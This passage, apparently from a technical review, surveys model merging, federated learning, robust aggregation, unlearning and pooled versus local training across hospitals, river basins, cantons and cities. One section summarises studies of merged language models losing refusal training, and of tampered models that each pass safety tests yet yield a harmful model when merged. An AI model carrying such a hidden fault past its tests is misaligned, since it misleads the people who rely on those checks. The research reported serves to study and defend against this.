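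Neither test shows what happens as regions are added, because each new model also added a new task. Researchers could isolate the effect of adding regions by dividing one task among more and more sites. The mammal photographs from the federated experiments would suit this well, since researchers have already split them by continent, by subcontinent and at random.

### Merged models in places they have never seen

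In *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging*, Chaves, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to the regional one. They used eight image collections, each with the same classes in several domains (subsets that differ in style, setting or source). For each domain, they merged the models from all the other domains and tested the result on the one left out.

Three of the collections contain images from different real sites or sources. TerraIncognita has pictures of ten animal species from automatic cameras at four locations. FedISIC has skin images from four hospitals, which the researchers divided into six domains by imaging device. RetinaDomains combines four separately collected sets of eye images. In the other collections, the domains differ mainly in visual style or background. DomainNet, for example, contains photographs, paintings and sketches of the same objects.

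| Collection | Base model | TIES | SCORE | Model trained on the target domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 22.7% | 47.0% | 46.9% | 82.2% |
| FedISIC | 23.1% | 50.4% | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| RetinaDomains | 24.4% | 37.8% | 35.9% | 48.7% |
| DomainNet | 56.1% | 53.2% | 58.7% | 74.4% |
| Average of all eight | 55.6% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 78.6% |

The figures are for the smallest of three CLIP networks, and the figures for the two medical collections give every class equal weight. SCORE is the researchers' own method. On the three collections from real sites, both merges did considerably better than the base model.

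Some of that improvement probably has little to do with combining sites. The base model could hardly do these tasks, so a single local model from another camera or hospital might also have beaten it easily. The main comparison includes neither such a model nor one trained on pooled data. Without the pooled model, it cannot show whether the remaining gap, 35 points on TerraIncognita, comes from merging or from the difficulty of recognising animals at a new location without local examples.

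Task arithmetic did worst, scoring 5.4 per cent on DomainNet. Chaves and colleagues fixed λ at 1 because tuning it would have required data from the unseen domain. Adding five models' changes at full strength probably overshot badly. Ambekar and colleagues set λ to 0.3, and in their tests task arithmetic usually came close to the plain average.

SCORE is designed to reduce conflicts between the models. In each layer, it breaks every model's change into a few main directions and finds a common set of directions for all the models. It keeps the part of each change that lies along a common direction and removes the most extreme values from the rest, which mixes different directions. Accuracy fell to 7.6 per cent when the researchers skipped this trimming.

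They designed the method this way because models trained on the same task in different domains overlapped more than models trained on unrelated tasks. They interpret this overlap as conflict, but their measure ignores the sign of each change, so identical changes would score as high as opposite ones. The overlap shows only that the regions' models changed the same parts of the network, possibly in the same direction.

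### Merging anew for each batch of inputs

All the methods so far produce one fixed model. Ambekar and colleagues instead merge the local models again for every batch of new images, which in their tests usually meant 32. Their reason is that a new hospital's images may resemble one source hospital on Monday and another on Tuesday. They work without labels and use each model's confidence as a guide to how well it suits the batch:

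1. Every local model classifies the images. The system calculates the entropy of each model's predictions, a measure of uncertainty that is low when the model puts most of the probability on one answer.
2. The encoder gets merging weights in inverse proportion to entropy. With entropies of 0.2 and 0.6, the first model gets 75 per cent of the weight and the second 25.
3. For the final layer, the system picks the model that is most confident and whose answers change least when it alters the images slightly. The other models get less weight the further their entropy is from that model's.
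4. The merged model classifies the batch, and the process starts again with the next one.

The final layer is treated separately because the sites' weights differ most in direction there, by more than 80 degrees in some pairs of models. Chaves and colleagues avoided this problem by using CLIP's text encoder as a fixed final layer for all the local models. Regions that plan to merge later could likewise agree on a fixed final layer before training.

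Ambekar and colleagues tested their method on five medical and four general image collections, again leaving out one domain at a time. The table gives the results for the medical collections and the camera-trap pictures, with the coarser of two image networks:

| Task | What separates the domains | Plain average | Ensemble | Adaptive merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal cell division | Tumour type | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.7% |
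| Organs on CT scans | Direction of the slice | 66.9% | 69.9% | 70.2% |
| Tumour tissue | Cancer type | 89.5% | 92.2% | 93.9% |
| Melanoma | Hair, rulers and other artefacts | 85.6% | 86.9% | 87.1% |
| Diabetic eye disease | Centre that took the images | 49.5% | 49.8% | 52.3% |
| Animals | Camera location | 27.6% | 30.4% | 32.2% |

Performance did not collapse under plain averaging in these tests. Adapting the merge improved on it by less than 5 points in every test, and by almost nothing for cell division. Only the eye images come from domains that correspond to medical centres, and there the gain was 2.8 points. Chaves and colleagues had higher accuracy on the animals, but they started from a different pretrained model. Ambekar and colleagues did not include pooled training either. They argue that hospitals often cannot share data and that pooling very different images may do harm, but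 they did not test whether it does.

With this method, a patient's result can depend on which other patients' images are in the same batch, because they all influence the merging weights. Confidence is also a poor guide when a model is confidently wrong, a weakness that Ambekar and colleagues acknowledge for images far from the training data. It doesn't help when regions give opposite answers to the same input either, since both models may be equally confident.

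*BD-Merging* (Xie and Lyu, 2026) sets the merging weights separately for each image. A small network called a router takes the image as input and sets how much of each local model's change to add to the base. Xie and Lyu trained the router without labels, on extra images from each task. The training encourages confident predictions and similar outputs for similar images, except where a measure of uncertainty suggests that neighbouring images have conflicting predictions.

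This method averaged 87.2 per cent on the eight tasks that Nguyen and colleagues merged, compared with 72.9 for TIES. Xie and Lyu then corrupted a fifth of the test images with noise, blur, fog, compression or similar faults. At the most severe of three levels, their method averaged 75.4 per cent and TIES averaged 61.5.

These averages greatly understate the damage because four-fifths of the images were still clean. If the method was as accurate on the clean images as before, it got only about 28 per cent of the spoiled ones right. The test also covers only artificial covariate shift. Fog added by software may differ from real fog, which also changes how people drive.

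Xie and Lyu also merged models for four tasks and tested them on four others. On those unseen tasks, every merged model was less accurate than the untouched base model:

| Method | Merged tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.3% | 57.0% |
| BD-Merging | 94.5% | 55.0% |
| TIES | 80.0% | 54.4% |
| Task arithmetic | 84.8% | 49.6% |

This seems to contradict Chaves and colleagues, whose merged models usually beat the base model on unseen domains. But their unseen domains contained the same classes as the training domains, such as the same ten species at another camera, whereas Xie and Lyu merged models trained on digits, traffic signs and satellite images and tested them on cars, scenes and textures. Using a driving model merged from two cities in a third is closer to what Chaves and colleagues tested, as long as the third city has the same kinds of road users. A new kind of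 vehicle or sign would bring it closer to Xie and Lyu's test.

The merging method that best preserves the local models' skills may not work best on new tasks. When Nguyen and colleagues merged models trained on six tasks and held out two others, RegMean++ scored 86.2 per cent on the merged tasks and TIES scored 73.0, but on the held-out tasks RegMean++ scored 48.9 per cent and TIES 51.7.

### Merging compared with ensembles

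The models in an ensemble don't need a common base, and loss barriers between them don't affect its predictions, so its accuracy is a useful benchmark for merging. If the ensemble is much more accurate than the merged model, engineers may decide that it justifies the extra computation.

In the experiments of Chaves and colleagues, SCORE beat an ensemble by 1.1 to 1.9 points on average, depending on the size of the network. Most of the other merging methods didn't beat the ensemble. With the smallest network, the ensemble scored 64.6 per cent, and only SCORE, TIES and TSV did better, out of eight merging methods. The same three did better with the largest network.

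In tests by Ambekar and colleagues, the ensemble was more accurate than the plain average in 12 of 18 comparisons (nine collections, each tested with two networks), including 9 of the 10 medical ones. Their adaptive merge beat the ensemble in all 18, by 0.2 to 5.7 points.

The adaptive merge, however, does not save computation, which is the usual reason for merging. Ambekar and colleagues point out that the merged model makes its final predictions in a single run, but the system first has to run every local model on every batch to measure each one's confidence. It therefore needs at least as much computation as an ensemble and has to keep all the models in memory. Fixed merges such as TIES and SCORE do save computation, which may matter little for two or three hospitals but a great deal for 50.

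### Robots and language models

In robotics, merging is attractive mainly because it avoids moving huge amounts of data. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) introduces Fleet-Merge, a method for merging policies, the functions that turn a robot's sensor readings into actions. Each robot trains a policy on its own data, and Fleet-Merge combines the weights of the finished policies into one policy. The paper estimates that collecting the raw data in one place would mean transferring terabytes a day, compared with megabytes for sending policies.

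According to the paper, the merged policy keeps skills that the separate policies learned. However, those policies were trained on different tasks as well as different datasets, so the experiment mainly tests whether skills can be combined. A regional test would give all the robots the same task in different buildings, where the same sensor reading might require different actions.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes language models for organisations that cannot share their text. The models use a mixture of experts, a network with several parallel parts and a router that decides which of them process each input. One expert learns from public text. Each organisation trains its own expert on its closed data, and the developers then join the experts without further joint training. In this report's terms, this is routing, because the experts' weights stay separate.

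If an organisation no longer wants its data used, the developers can switch off its expert without retraining anything. With an averaged model, they would have to merge the stored local models again.

The developers tested the approach on public text and seven specialised collections they had built to imitate closed data. Adding the specialised experts to the public one improved results by a relative 41 per cent on average, so a score of 40 would become about 56. The combined model also did 10.1 per cent better on average than earlier merging methods.

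*FlexOlmo* also outperformed a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data without restrictions, using the same amount of computation. This comparison with pooled training suggests that keeping data apart need not reduce quality for the same amount of computation, though the pooled model might catch up with more training.

The seven collections represent different kinds of text, which a router can often recognise from the input. Regional differences may be harder to recognise. A router that chooses experts by subject matter could easily pick the wrong city's expert for a question about turning right on red.

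## Experiments on how one region's faults reach the merged model

A merged model can inherit a local model's faults as well as its skills. In language models, researchers have mostly studied the loss of the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) showed in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that merging one misaligned model with several aligned ones can make the result unsafe. Later experiments have looked at how a local model loses its safety training and which behaviours survive a merge.

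### Safety training in merged language models

A region can undo a model's safety training by accident. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers took models that had refused every harmful test request and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples of ordinary instructions. One model then answered 83 per cent of the harmful requests. Choosing examples that conflicted less with the safety training reduced this to 54.2 per cent, but no model stayed safe. A hospital that fine-tunes a shared language model on its own letters could therefore contribute a model that no longer refuses reliably.

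*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers averaged two instruction-tuned models, each with its own base version, in varying proportions. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell towards the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model. The results for these two models fit that claim, but averaging two models' weights does not guarantee that the merged model's behaviour will fall between theirs. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that tampered models can each pass safety tests and still produce a harmful model when merged, so the merged model needs testing even if every local model has passed.

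One model without safety training doesn't always spoil the merge. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of a small language model. One learned to grade how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale, and the other to refuse prompts designed to trick it into harmful answers. They then merged the two with equal shares:

| Model | Correct harm grades | Tricks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
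|---|---|---|---|
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |

The merged model kept almost all of the refusal behaviour, even though the grading model hardly ever refused, but it lost the grading skill. The two sets of weight changes were nearly at right angles, so overall they didn't oppose each other. But refusal training had moved the weights four to five times as far as grading training in every layer. Plain averaging halves both changes, and only the larger one still worked at half strength. TIES favours large changes even more, and it resolved 73.5 per cent of the sign conflicts in favour of the refusing model.

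The refusing model had also trained on about 29 times as many examples. When Choudhary and colleagues trained both models on 9,000 examples each, three of the four merging methods still produced models that scored 10.5 per cent or less on grading. The fourth produced a model that scored 20.0 per cent but refused only 29.2 per cent of the tricks. All these grading scores are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the original model scored 0.3 per cent, so many of the wrong answers may contain no usable grade. The experiment covers only one small model and one pair of skills, but it suggests that the region whose training changed the weights most can override the others, whether its behaviour is better or worse than theirs.

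Some faults fade faster than others. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) used models that had been trained to give bad advice in a narrow field, such as medicine or finance, and had then begun to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The researchers diluted each model with a harmless add-on of matching size. The general misbehaviour disappeared before the bad advice in the trained field did. A merged medical model could therefore pass a general safety test and still give dangerous medical advice.

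Merging can also repair some of the damage. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) averaged a fine-tuned model with its earlier version, which reduced the loss of safety while improving performance on the new task. This needs no safety data, so a region could do it before sending its model in. *AlignMerge* (2025) instead constrains the merge to stay close to a safety-trained model. In some of its examples, plain merges give answers that pass a toxicity filter but have drifted from those of the safety-trained model. A team relying on the filter would miss this drift.

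### Wrong labels and corrupted updates

In federated learning, a fault as ordinary as careless labelling in one region can affect the shared model in every round. For example, when hospitals train a model to outline organs or tumours on scans, some may draw the outlines inconsistently or miss a structure. According to *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026), averaging passes these errors on to hospitals whose labels are clean. Because nobody can inspect all the data in one place, engineers may not notice the errors until the model's performance drops.

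Overall accuracy can hide much of the damage. A hospital model trained with corrupted updates could be right about most patients but miss nearly everyone with a rare disease. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) compared federated averaging with and without corrupted updates. Corruption reduced accuracy from 84.1 to 67.7 per cent and the F1 score for the rare class from 0.722 to 0.030. The F1 score is high only if the model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

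Accuracy can rise while a fault spreads. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) tested merging models in a single round, using law school records. With FedNolowe, an existing method, raising the share of unreliable participants from 20 to 40 per cent increased accuracy from 86.6 to 87.9 per cent, but it also widened the gap between two groups in how often the model predicted a favourable outcome, from 9 to 15 percentage points.

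### Robust aggregation

Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that a few extreme values cannot move far. The median takes the middle value for each weight. The trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Suppose five regions send values of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9 for some weight. The mean is 2.6, while the median and the trimmed mean (dropping one value at each end) are both 1.

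Using the median gives considerable protection against faulty values. *FedRAD* (2021) gives an example with ten participants whose values average 3. If one of them reports 1,005 instead of 5, the mean rises to 103 but the median stays at 3. It is still 3 when four of the ten report values above 1,000. In the experiment with the rare class, trimming raised the F1 score from 0.030 to 0.393, well short of the 0.722 without corruption. Adding random noise to protect privacy reduced the score to 0.119, because trimming depends on the order of the values and noise scrambles it.

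Other rules work on whole updates. Krum picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and centred clipping limits how far any one update can pull the result.

The 9 may be a fault or a correct value. If the number sets how early a car brakes, four dry cities might need 1 and a snowy city 9. The median would then give the snowy city a value that is far too low. If the 9 comes from a broken sensor, the mean gives the other four cities a value that is too high. The five reports are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the reports can tell the cases apart. To find out, someone has to check the sensor or test the value on local roads.

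Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, put a number on this difficulty. For a good robust rule, the expected squared distance between its result and the honest participants' mean is at most

c × δ × ρ²

where δ is the share of faulty participants, ρ² measures how much honest updates differ from one another, and c is a constant. They also prove that no rule can do better in general, apart from the constant. If the honest regions are identical, a faulty one is easy to recognise and the error is zero. The more they differ, the more harm a faulty region can do while looking like an unusual one.

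### What robust rules do to honest but unusual regions

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi also tested the rules with no faulty participants, so that any loss of accuracy came from the protective rules themselves. Twenty participants trained on handwritten digits, some of which were much rarer than others. With the data mixed at random, every rule scored about 98 or 99 per cent. When the participants' data differed, plain averaging still scored 98.8 per cent and centred clipping lost no accuracy, but Krum fell to 89.9, the geometric median to 82.6 and the median to 80.4. These last three had learned only the two or three most common digits.

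The accuracy lost by using a robust merging rule varies a great deal between experiments, so a rule's results on one dataset are a poor guide to how much accuracy it will lose on another. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023), the median, the geometric median and Krum did little better than guessing on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 pictures, even without attackers, while the mean and trimmed mean stayed at around 80 per cent. In *Fed-Credit* (2024), the median and the trimmed mean both scored about 96 per cent on unevenly divided digits, as high as plain averaging, and Krum scored 85.3 per cent.

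Engineers also have to guess how many participants are faulty. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) found that accuracy generally falls as the assumed number rises above the true one, and falls faster when participants' data differ more. Assuming more faulty participants makes the merging rule discard more information from honest ones.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed a remedy called bucketing, which averages the updates in small random groups before applying the robust rule. Suppose half the regions report +1 and half report −1. The mean is 0, but if one more region reports +1, the median becomes +1. If the updates are first averaged in random pairs, about half the averages are 0 and the rest are split between +1 and −1, so the median is usually 0. But one faulty update corrupts the average of its whole pair, which can double the share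 of bad inputs.

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, points out that bucketing cannot protect a group of four hospitals against even one faulty member, and that Krum's guarantee needs at least five hospitals. He tested eight merging rules on real divisions of medical data: heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer survival in six regions (four in the United States, plus Canada and Europe), and skin lesions at six centres. He made each hospital or region faulty in turn, and did the same with each pair.

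The rules that ignored hospital size gave less influence to whichever site's updates were most unusual. In the heart data, this was the Swiss hospital, which supplied 6 per cent of the training records. In the other two datasets, larger sites tended to lose influence. Robust rules therefore don't always penalise small regions, and they can also reduce the influence of a large hospital with unusual patients.

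Weighting the hospitals by the amount of data can let one of them determine the merged model. A weighted median always returns the value of a participant with more than half the weight. One skin centre held 53.4 per cent of the training images, so it alone determined the model, and the median offered no protection when that centre was faulty.

Malkani also separated the harm done by corrupted updates from the harm of losing the faulty hospital's good data, by repeating each run without that hospital. When the largest skin centre turned faulty, the unweighted robust rules lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points from its absence alone and another 2.3 to 3.8 from its corrupted updates. Losing the largest heart hospital's data lowered accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 points, and the corruption changed accuracy by less than 3 points either way. Much of the apparent failure of robust aggregation would therefore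 happen under any rule that excluded the hospital completely. The models were simple, with only a final linear layer trained on the skin images, so the figures may differ for networks trained in full.

An average over all participants can hide low accuracy for a few of them. *FUSE* (2026) therefore also reports accuracy for the worst-served tenth of participants, which would reveal a rule that protects most regions by ignoring a few.

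### Removing one region after the merge

After a plain one-off average, a region is easy to remove if someone has kept its local model. In the example with five regions, the merged weight is 2.6 and the faulty region's weight is 9. Removing that region gives (5 × 2.6 − 9)/4 = 1, exactly the merged weight the other four would have produced alone.

Repeated averaging makes this much harder. After the first round, every region starts training from 2.6, so the other regions' updates also depend on the 9. Subtracting the faulty region's own updates doesn't remove that indirect influence. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) explains that the server has no access to the data, so removal methods usually have to work from stored updates or estimates of influence, and the removal may be incomplete.

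The most reliable way to remove a region's influence is to retrain the model without that region. *Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (2025) calls removal effective if the repaired model performs about the same as one trained as though the removed participant had never joined. Researchers compare the two models' accuracy on the removed data and test whether an outsider can tell which records were used in training. Low accuracy on the removed data is not always a good sign, since the model may have learned the same things from other regions' data.

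Some removal methods come close to the accuracy of full retraining. When *FedCARE* (2026) removed one participant from a model trained on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 pictures, the model's accuracy was 78.52 per cent, compared with 78.63 after full retraining. But removal may not last. *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024) continued ordinary training after the removal and found that the removed influence returned with three earlier methods, which a single test immediately after the removal would have missed.

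The work of removing a faulty region's influence includes preparations made before anyone knew the region was faulty. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026) simulates 64 participants, one of which has corrupted labels, and counts the communication and computation used in both training and removal, plus the memory needed to store old models and updates. Some methods alter the original training to make later removal easier, so counting only the removal would understate the resources they use. Even perfect removal discards whatever good data the region had, which was the larger loss in Malkani's hospital experiments.

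Engineers sometimes try to subtract an unwanted behaviour, such as bias, rather than a known region's contribution. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, aggressive subtraction often damages fluency and performance on other tasks. The weight changes associated with a behaviour also affect other skills. Removing a stored local model from a plain average, by contrast, leaves exactly the average of the remaining models.

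### Keeping the local parts separate

*FlexOlmo*, the language model with separately trained experts, avoids most of this difficulty. Organisations leave the shared layers frozen, so switching off an expert removes what the model learned from that organisation's data. When the developers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks.

Keeping the models separate also preserved skills better than averaging them. In a test with four models, the mathematics specialist scored 50.4 on mathematics, a plain average of the models scored 17.5, and *FlexOlmo* scored 50.7. Across all tasks, the plain average scored 39.6, an ensemble 43.4 and *FlexOlmo* 47.8. A standard mixture of experts trained on all the data scored 51.5 but needed twice the computation.

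Keeping experts separate could preserve their faults. Averaging weakens a fault along with everything else, but a separate expert keeps it at full strength for the inputs that the router sends there. An expert can also carry private text into the combined model. The developers tested this by giving models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and checking whether the models could complete the documents almost word for word. The mathematics expert reproduced 1.6 per cent of the documents and the combined model 0.7 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model not trained on them. The developers recommend privacy-protecting training for experts that learn from sensitive data.

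Regions can also share only part of a model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) lets each participant keep its own final layer and uses robust aggregation only for the layers that turn inputs into features. They argue that a single shared model fits poorly under concept shift, and that this also weakens protection against faulty participants. With local final layers, honest participants' updates to the shared layers become more alike as training proceeds, and the error bound no longer contains a term that more data and training cannot reduce. In the braking example, the snowy city could store its 9 in its own final layer, where the median of the other cities' values would not overwrite it. A 9 from a broken sensor would also stay local, but cars in the city with that sensor would still brake at the wrong time.

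## Experiments on local against pooled training, and on regions never seen

Giving each city its own part of a model makes sense only if the city's own data are a better guide to local conditions than the pooled data from all cities. The simplest test compares a local model with a pooled one in the local model's region, without any merging.

### River basins

In *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) compared local with pooled training of rainfall–runoff models, which use the weather over a river basin to predict how much water the river will carry. Their data came from 531 basins in the United States. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence, here 365 days of weather, and keeps a running memory of it. The researchers trained one network on all 531 basins together and a separate local network for each basin, using nine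 years of data, and tested them on a different ten years. They repeated the training ten times from different random starts. To give the local networks a fair chance, they tuned each one's settings to its own basin.

The main score was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the river's average flow. The pooled network scored higher overall across the basins. Its main advantage was that it followed the river's rises and falls more closely, especially the high flows. It was only slightly better at timing the peaks and little or no better at getting the average flow right.

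An LSTM of this design cannot predict flows above a fixed limit, because it multiplies each of its hidden values, which lie between −1 and 1, by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. With weights of 2, −3 and 1 and a constant of 0.5, it can never predict more than 6.5, however heavy the rain. Training on one quiet river is unlikely to produce large weights. In the test years, more than 6,000 flows exceeded the limit of their basin's local network, while only 10 exceeded the pooled network's limit. Those 6,000 flows are roughly 0.3 per cent of the daily records, but they include the floods that people most want to know about. Kratzert and colleagues attribute the pooled network's higher limit to more varied training data, but some of the difference may come from network size, since the pooled network had 256 hidden values and the local ones had 8 to 32.

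The researchers also trained networks on random groups of basins. The median score kept rising with group size, up to the full set of 531. Groups of similar basins, formed by geography or by 25 attributes such as climate, soil and vegetation, did better than random groups of about the same size but still worse on average than the full set.

In some basins, a network trained on fewer basins did significantly better than the pooled network. Kratzert and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which basins these would be, either from scores in earlier years or from the basins' attributes.

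The advice in the paper's title also doesn't apply to every kind of model. The paper includes results for two traditional models, in which hydrologists fix the equations and adjust parameters to fit the data. Both did better when fitted to one basin at a time, probably because pooled fitting requires one set of parameters to work for every basin, whereas a large network can learn different responses for different basins.

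To do that, the network needs inputs that distinguish the basins, such as soil type, because sand absorbs more rain than clay. The paper doesn't compare pooled networks with and without such inputs, so it is unclear how much of the advantage depends on them.

The article is an opinion piece meant to change how hydrologists work. The researchers surveyed 150 recent papers, 122 of which used models trained on individual basins. The article's experiments support pooling over purely local training, but they do not test the obvious compromise of training on all basins and then fine-tuning on one, which the researchers expect to do better still.

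### Many small and unequal locations

*CTRL Your Shift* (Jain, Rothenhäusler and colleagues, 2025) develops a compromise between local and pooled training for data from many locations, some of them very small. One application is placing asylum seekers in Switzerland's 26 cantons, where officials are piloting an algorithm that uses each person's predicted chance of finding work. A pooled model may blur the differences between cantons, and a local model for a small canton has little data to train on.

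They analysed this trade-off for a simple model that predicts the average outcome within fixed groups of people. Suppose a location has n examples and could add m examples from elsewhere. Leaving out a factor common to both cases, the expected error beyond what is unavoidable is

own data only: 1/n

with the added data: s × (m/(n + m))² + 1/(n + m)

where s measures how much the two locations differ. Rearranging shows that the added data help only if s is less than 1/n + 1/m. Suppose s is 0.005 and the other location offers 900 examples. A location with 100 examples of its own cuts its error from 0.0100 to 0.0051 by adding them. A location with 10,000 examples raises its error from 0.00010 to 0.00013. The same neighbour helps the small location and harms the large one. The formula assumes that every example counts equally and that the differences between locations are random. Partial pooling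 would limit the harm by giving the neighbour less weight.

Their method, CTRL, starts from a pooled model and adds a correction for each location:

1. Train a model on the data of all locations, with the location as one of its inputs.
2. Calculate what this model gets wrong in each location, and train a small model there to predict those errors.
3. For a given location, say Alaska, find the set of locations whose error models, averaged in proportion to their data, best predict Alaska's errors on examples held back from training. Repeat this with 250 random divisions of the data and rank the locations by how often they were chosen.
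4. Add locations to Alaska's group in that order, up to a total of ten, and keep the smallest group that does about as well as the best. Train one correction on the group's data and add it to the pooled prediction.

In the researchers' example, which predicts whether adults have finished high school, Alaska's group also includes Hawaii, Montana and North Carolina. If no other location helps, a location's correction uses only its own data.

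The table gives mean squared errors with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. "Small" means the smallest third of locations.

| Data | Pooled | Local | CTRL | Pooled, small | Local, small | CTRL, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, Swiss cantons | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.107 | 0.109 | 0.126 | 0.108 |
| Schooling, US states | 0.152 | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.170 | 0.153 |
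| Artificial data, 50 locations | 0.215 | 0.191 | 0.170 | 0.229 | 0.211 | 0.183 |

Pooled training beat local training in both real datasets, and in Switzerland the gap was much wider in the small cantons. Local training did better on the artificial data, where the researchers had made 70 per cent of each person's chance of success depend on a local rule. It also did slightly better on British asylum decisions (0.189 against 0.192), where the groups were nationalities instead of places. On real data, Jain and colleagues' results mostly agree with the hydrologists' finding that pooling beats purely local training.

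CTRL's advantage over pooling was small on the two real geographic datasets. The pooled model was a strong baseline because it took location as an input and could learn some local differences. For placement, the researchers also looked at people whom officials had sent to a canton for which a model ranked them in the top fifth. Of the people CTRL ranked this highly, 39.0 per cent found work within two years, compared with 37.6 per cent for the pooled model and 30.7 per cent for the local models.

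### Rainfall in regions left out of training

A company entering a third city has no local data to pool. It needs to know how much worse its model will perform there, and whether training in more regions would have helped. WILDS, a 2021 collection of test datasets, set an early pattern for experiments on unseen regions. One of its tasks was to estimate wealth from satellite images of African countries that were missing from the training data.

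*RainShift* (Harder, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to rainfall. Global weather data are too coarse for planning flood defences, so researchers train networks to turn them into finer maps, in this case from a resolution of about 25 kilometres to about 10. The training needs detailed rainfall records, but ground-based radar stations are scarce in much of the Global South. Harder and colleagues instead used satellite records, which cover both rich and poor regions, so they could check the predictions everywhere.

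The experiments used 18 regions, each 20 degrees of latitude by 20 of longitude. Twelve were for training and six only for testing. The training regions were combined into four nested sets: western North America alone; three regions in North America and Europe; six regions, adding East Asia and eastern Australia; and all twelve. Training used data from 2001 to 2020, and testing used data from 2021 and 2022.

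They tested three kinds of network. A ResNet produces a single map, while a GAN and a diffusion model each produce several plausible ones. The score compares the whole range of predictions with the rainfall recorded by satellite, and for a single prediction it equals the average absolute error. The table shows the GAN's scores in millimetres per hour, where lower is better:

| Test region | Simple interpolation | 1 training region | 3 regions | 6 regions | 12 regions | Trained in the test region |
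|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Horn | 0.120 | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.077 |
| Amazon Basin | 0.258 | 0.179 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.167 | 0.180 |
| West Africa | 0.113 | 0.093 | 0.088 | 0.080 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| Horn of Africa | 0.084 | 0.055 | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.053 |
| Tibetan Plateau | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Melanesia | 0.434 | 0.326 | 0.324 | 0.288 | 0.272 | 0.272 |

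A GAN trained only on western North America beat simple interpolation in every test region. Training on twelve regions instead of one reduced the error everywhere, by 17 per cent in West Africa and Melanesia but by only about 2 per cent in the Horn of Africa. Adding the second and third regions helped little and made the Tibetan results worse.

When trained on twelve other regions, the GAN matched or beat a GAN trained only on the test region in four of the six cases. Local data may still have helped in those cases, because the local GAN had only one region's data to learn from. To measure the effect of leaving out local data, Harder and colleagues would also have to train a pooled model that includes the test region. The diffusion model depended more on local data. Its error at Cape Horn was 30 per cent higher when trained only on North America than when trained locally. On the Tibetan Plateau,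 its error was still 17 per cent higher than the local model's when trained on all twelve regions.

Varied training data also prevented the worst failures. The ResNet trained on North America alone had an error of 0.308 in West Africa, almost three times that of interpolation. On the much drier Tibetan Plateau, its calculations broke down, giving an average error of more than 18,000 millimetres per hour. With three training regions, the errors fell to 0.080 in West Africa and 0.034 on the Tibetan Plateau.

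Harder and colleagues also tried to fix the problem without retraining, using quantile mapping. Suppose 2 millimetres is heavier than 90 per cent of the rainfall values in Tibet, and the value at the same rank in North America is 5 millimetres. The method changes the 2 to a 5 before it enters the network, then converts the network's prediction back. This needs past weather inputs from the new region but no detailed rainfall records.

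With this correction, the ResNet's error fell to 0.079 in West Africa and 0.025 in Tibet. The other two networks also improved in both places. But the GAN's error at Cape Horn rose from 0.075 to 0.093, and the diffusion model's in Melanesia rose from 0.295 to 0.310. Cape Horn was the only test region whose rainfall inputs already resembled North America's, so there was little to correct. The method cannot help where the same coarse weather produces a different local pattern of rain.

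The four training sets differ in size, variety and how closely any of their regions resembles the test region, so the experiment doesn't show which of these matters most. It also covers only pooled training. The nearest equivalent for merged models is Chaves and colleagues' work on camera sites and medical images left out of the merge.

### Driving in another city

In ordinary driving tests, the training and test drives often come from the same streets, and *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) argues that this inflates scores. It compares two versions of each model on 7,941 samples that none of them trained on. One version may have trained on other drives through the same places, while the other has not.

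A change of city can have a large effect. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports on a driving network trained only in Boston and tested in three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left:

| Place | Error of planned path | Collision rate | Error after adaptation | Collision rate after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% | – | – |
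| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% | 1.25 m | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% | 0.90 m | 0.25% |
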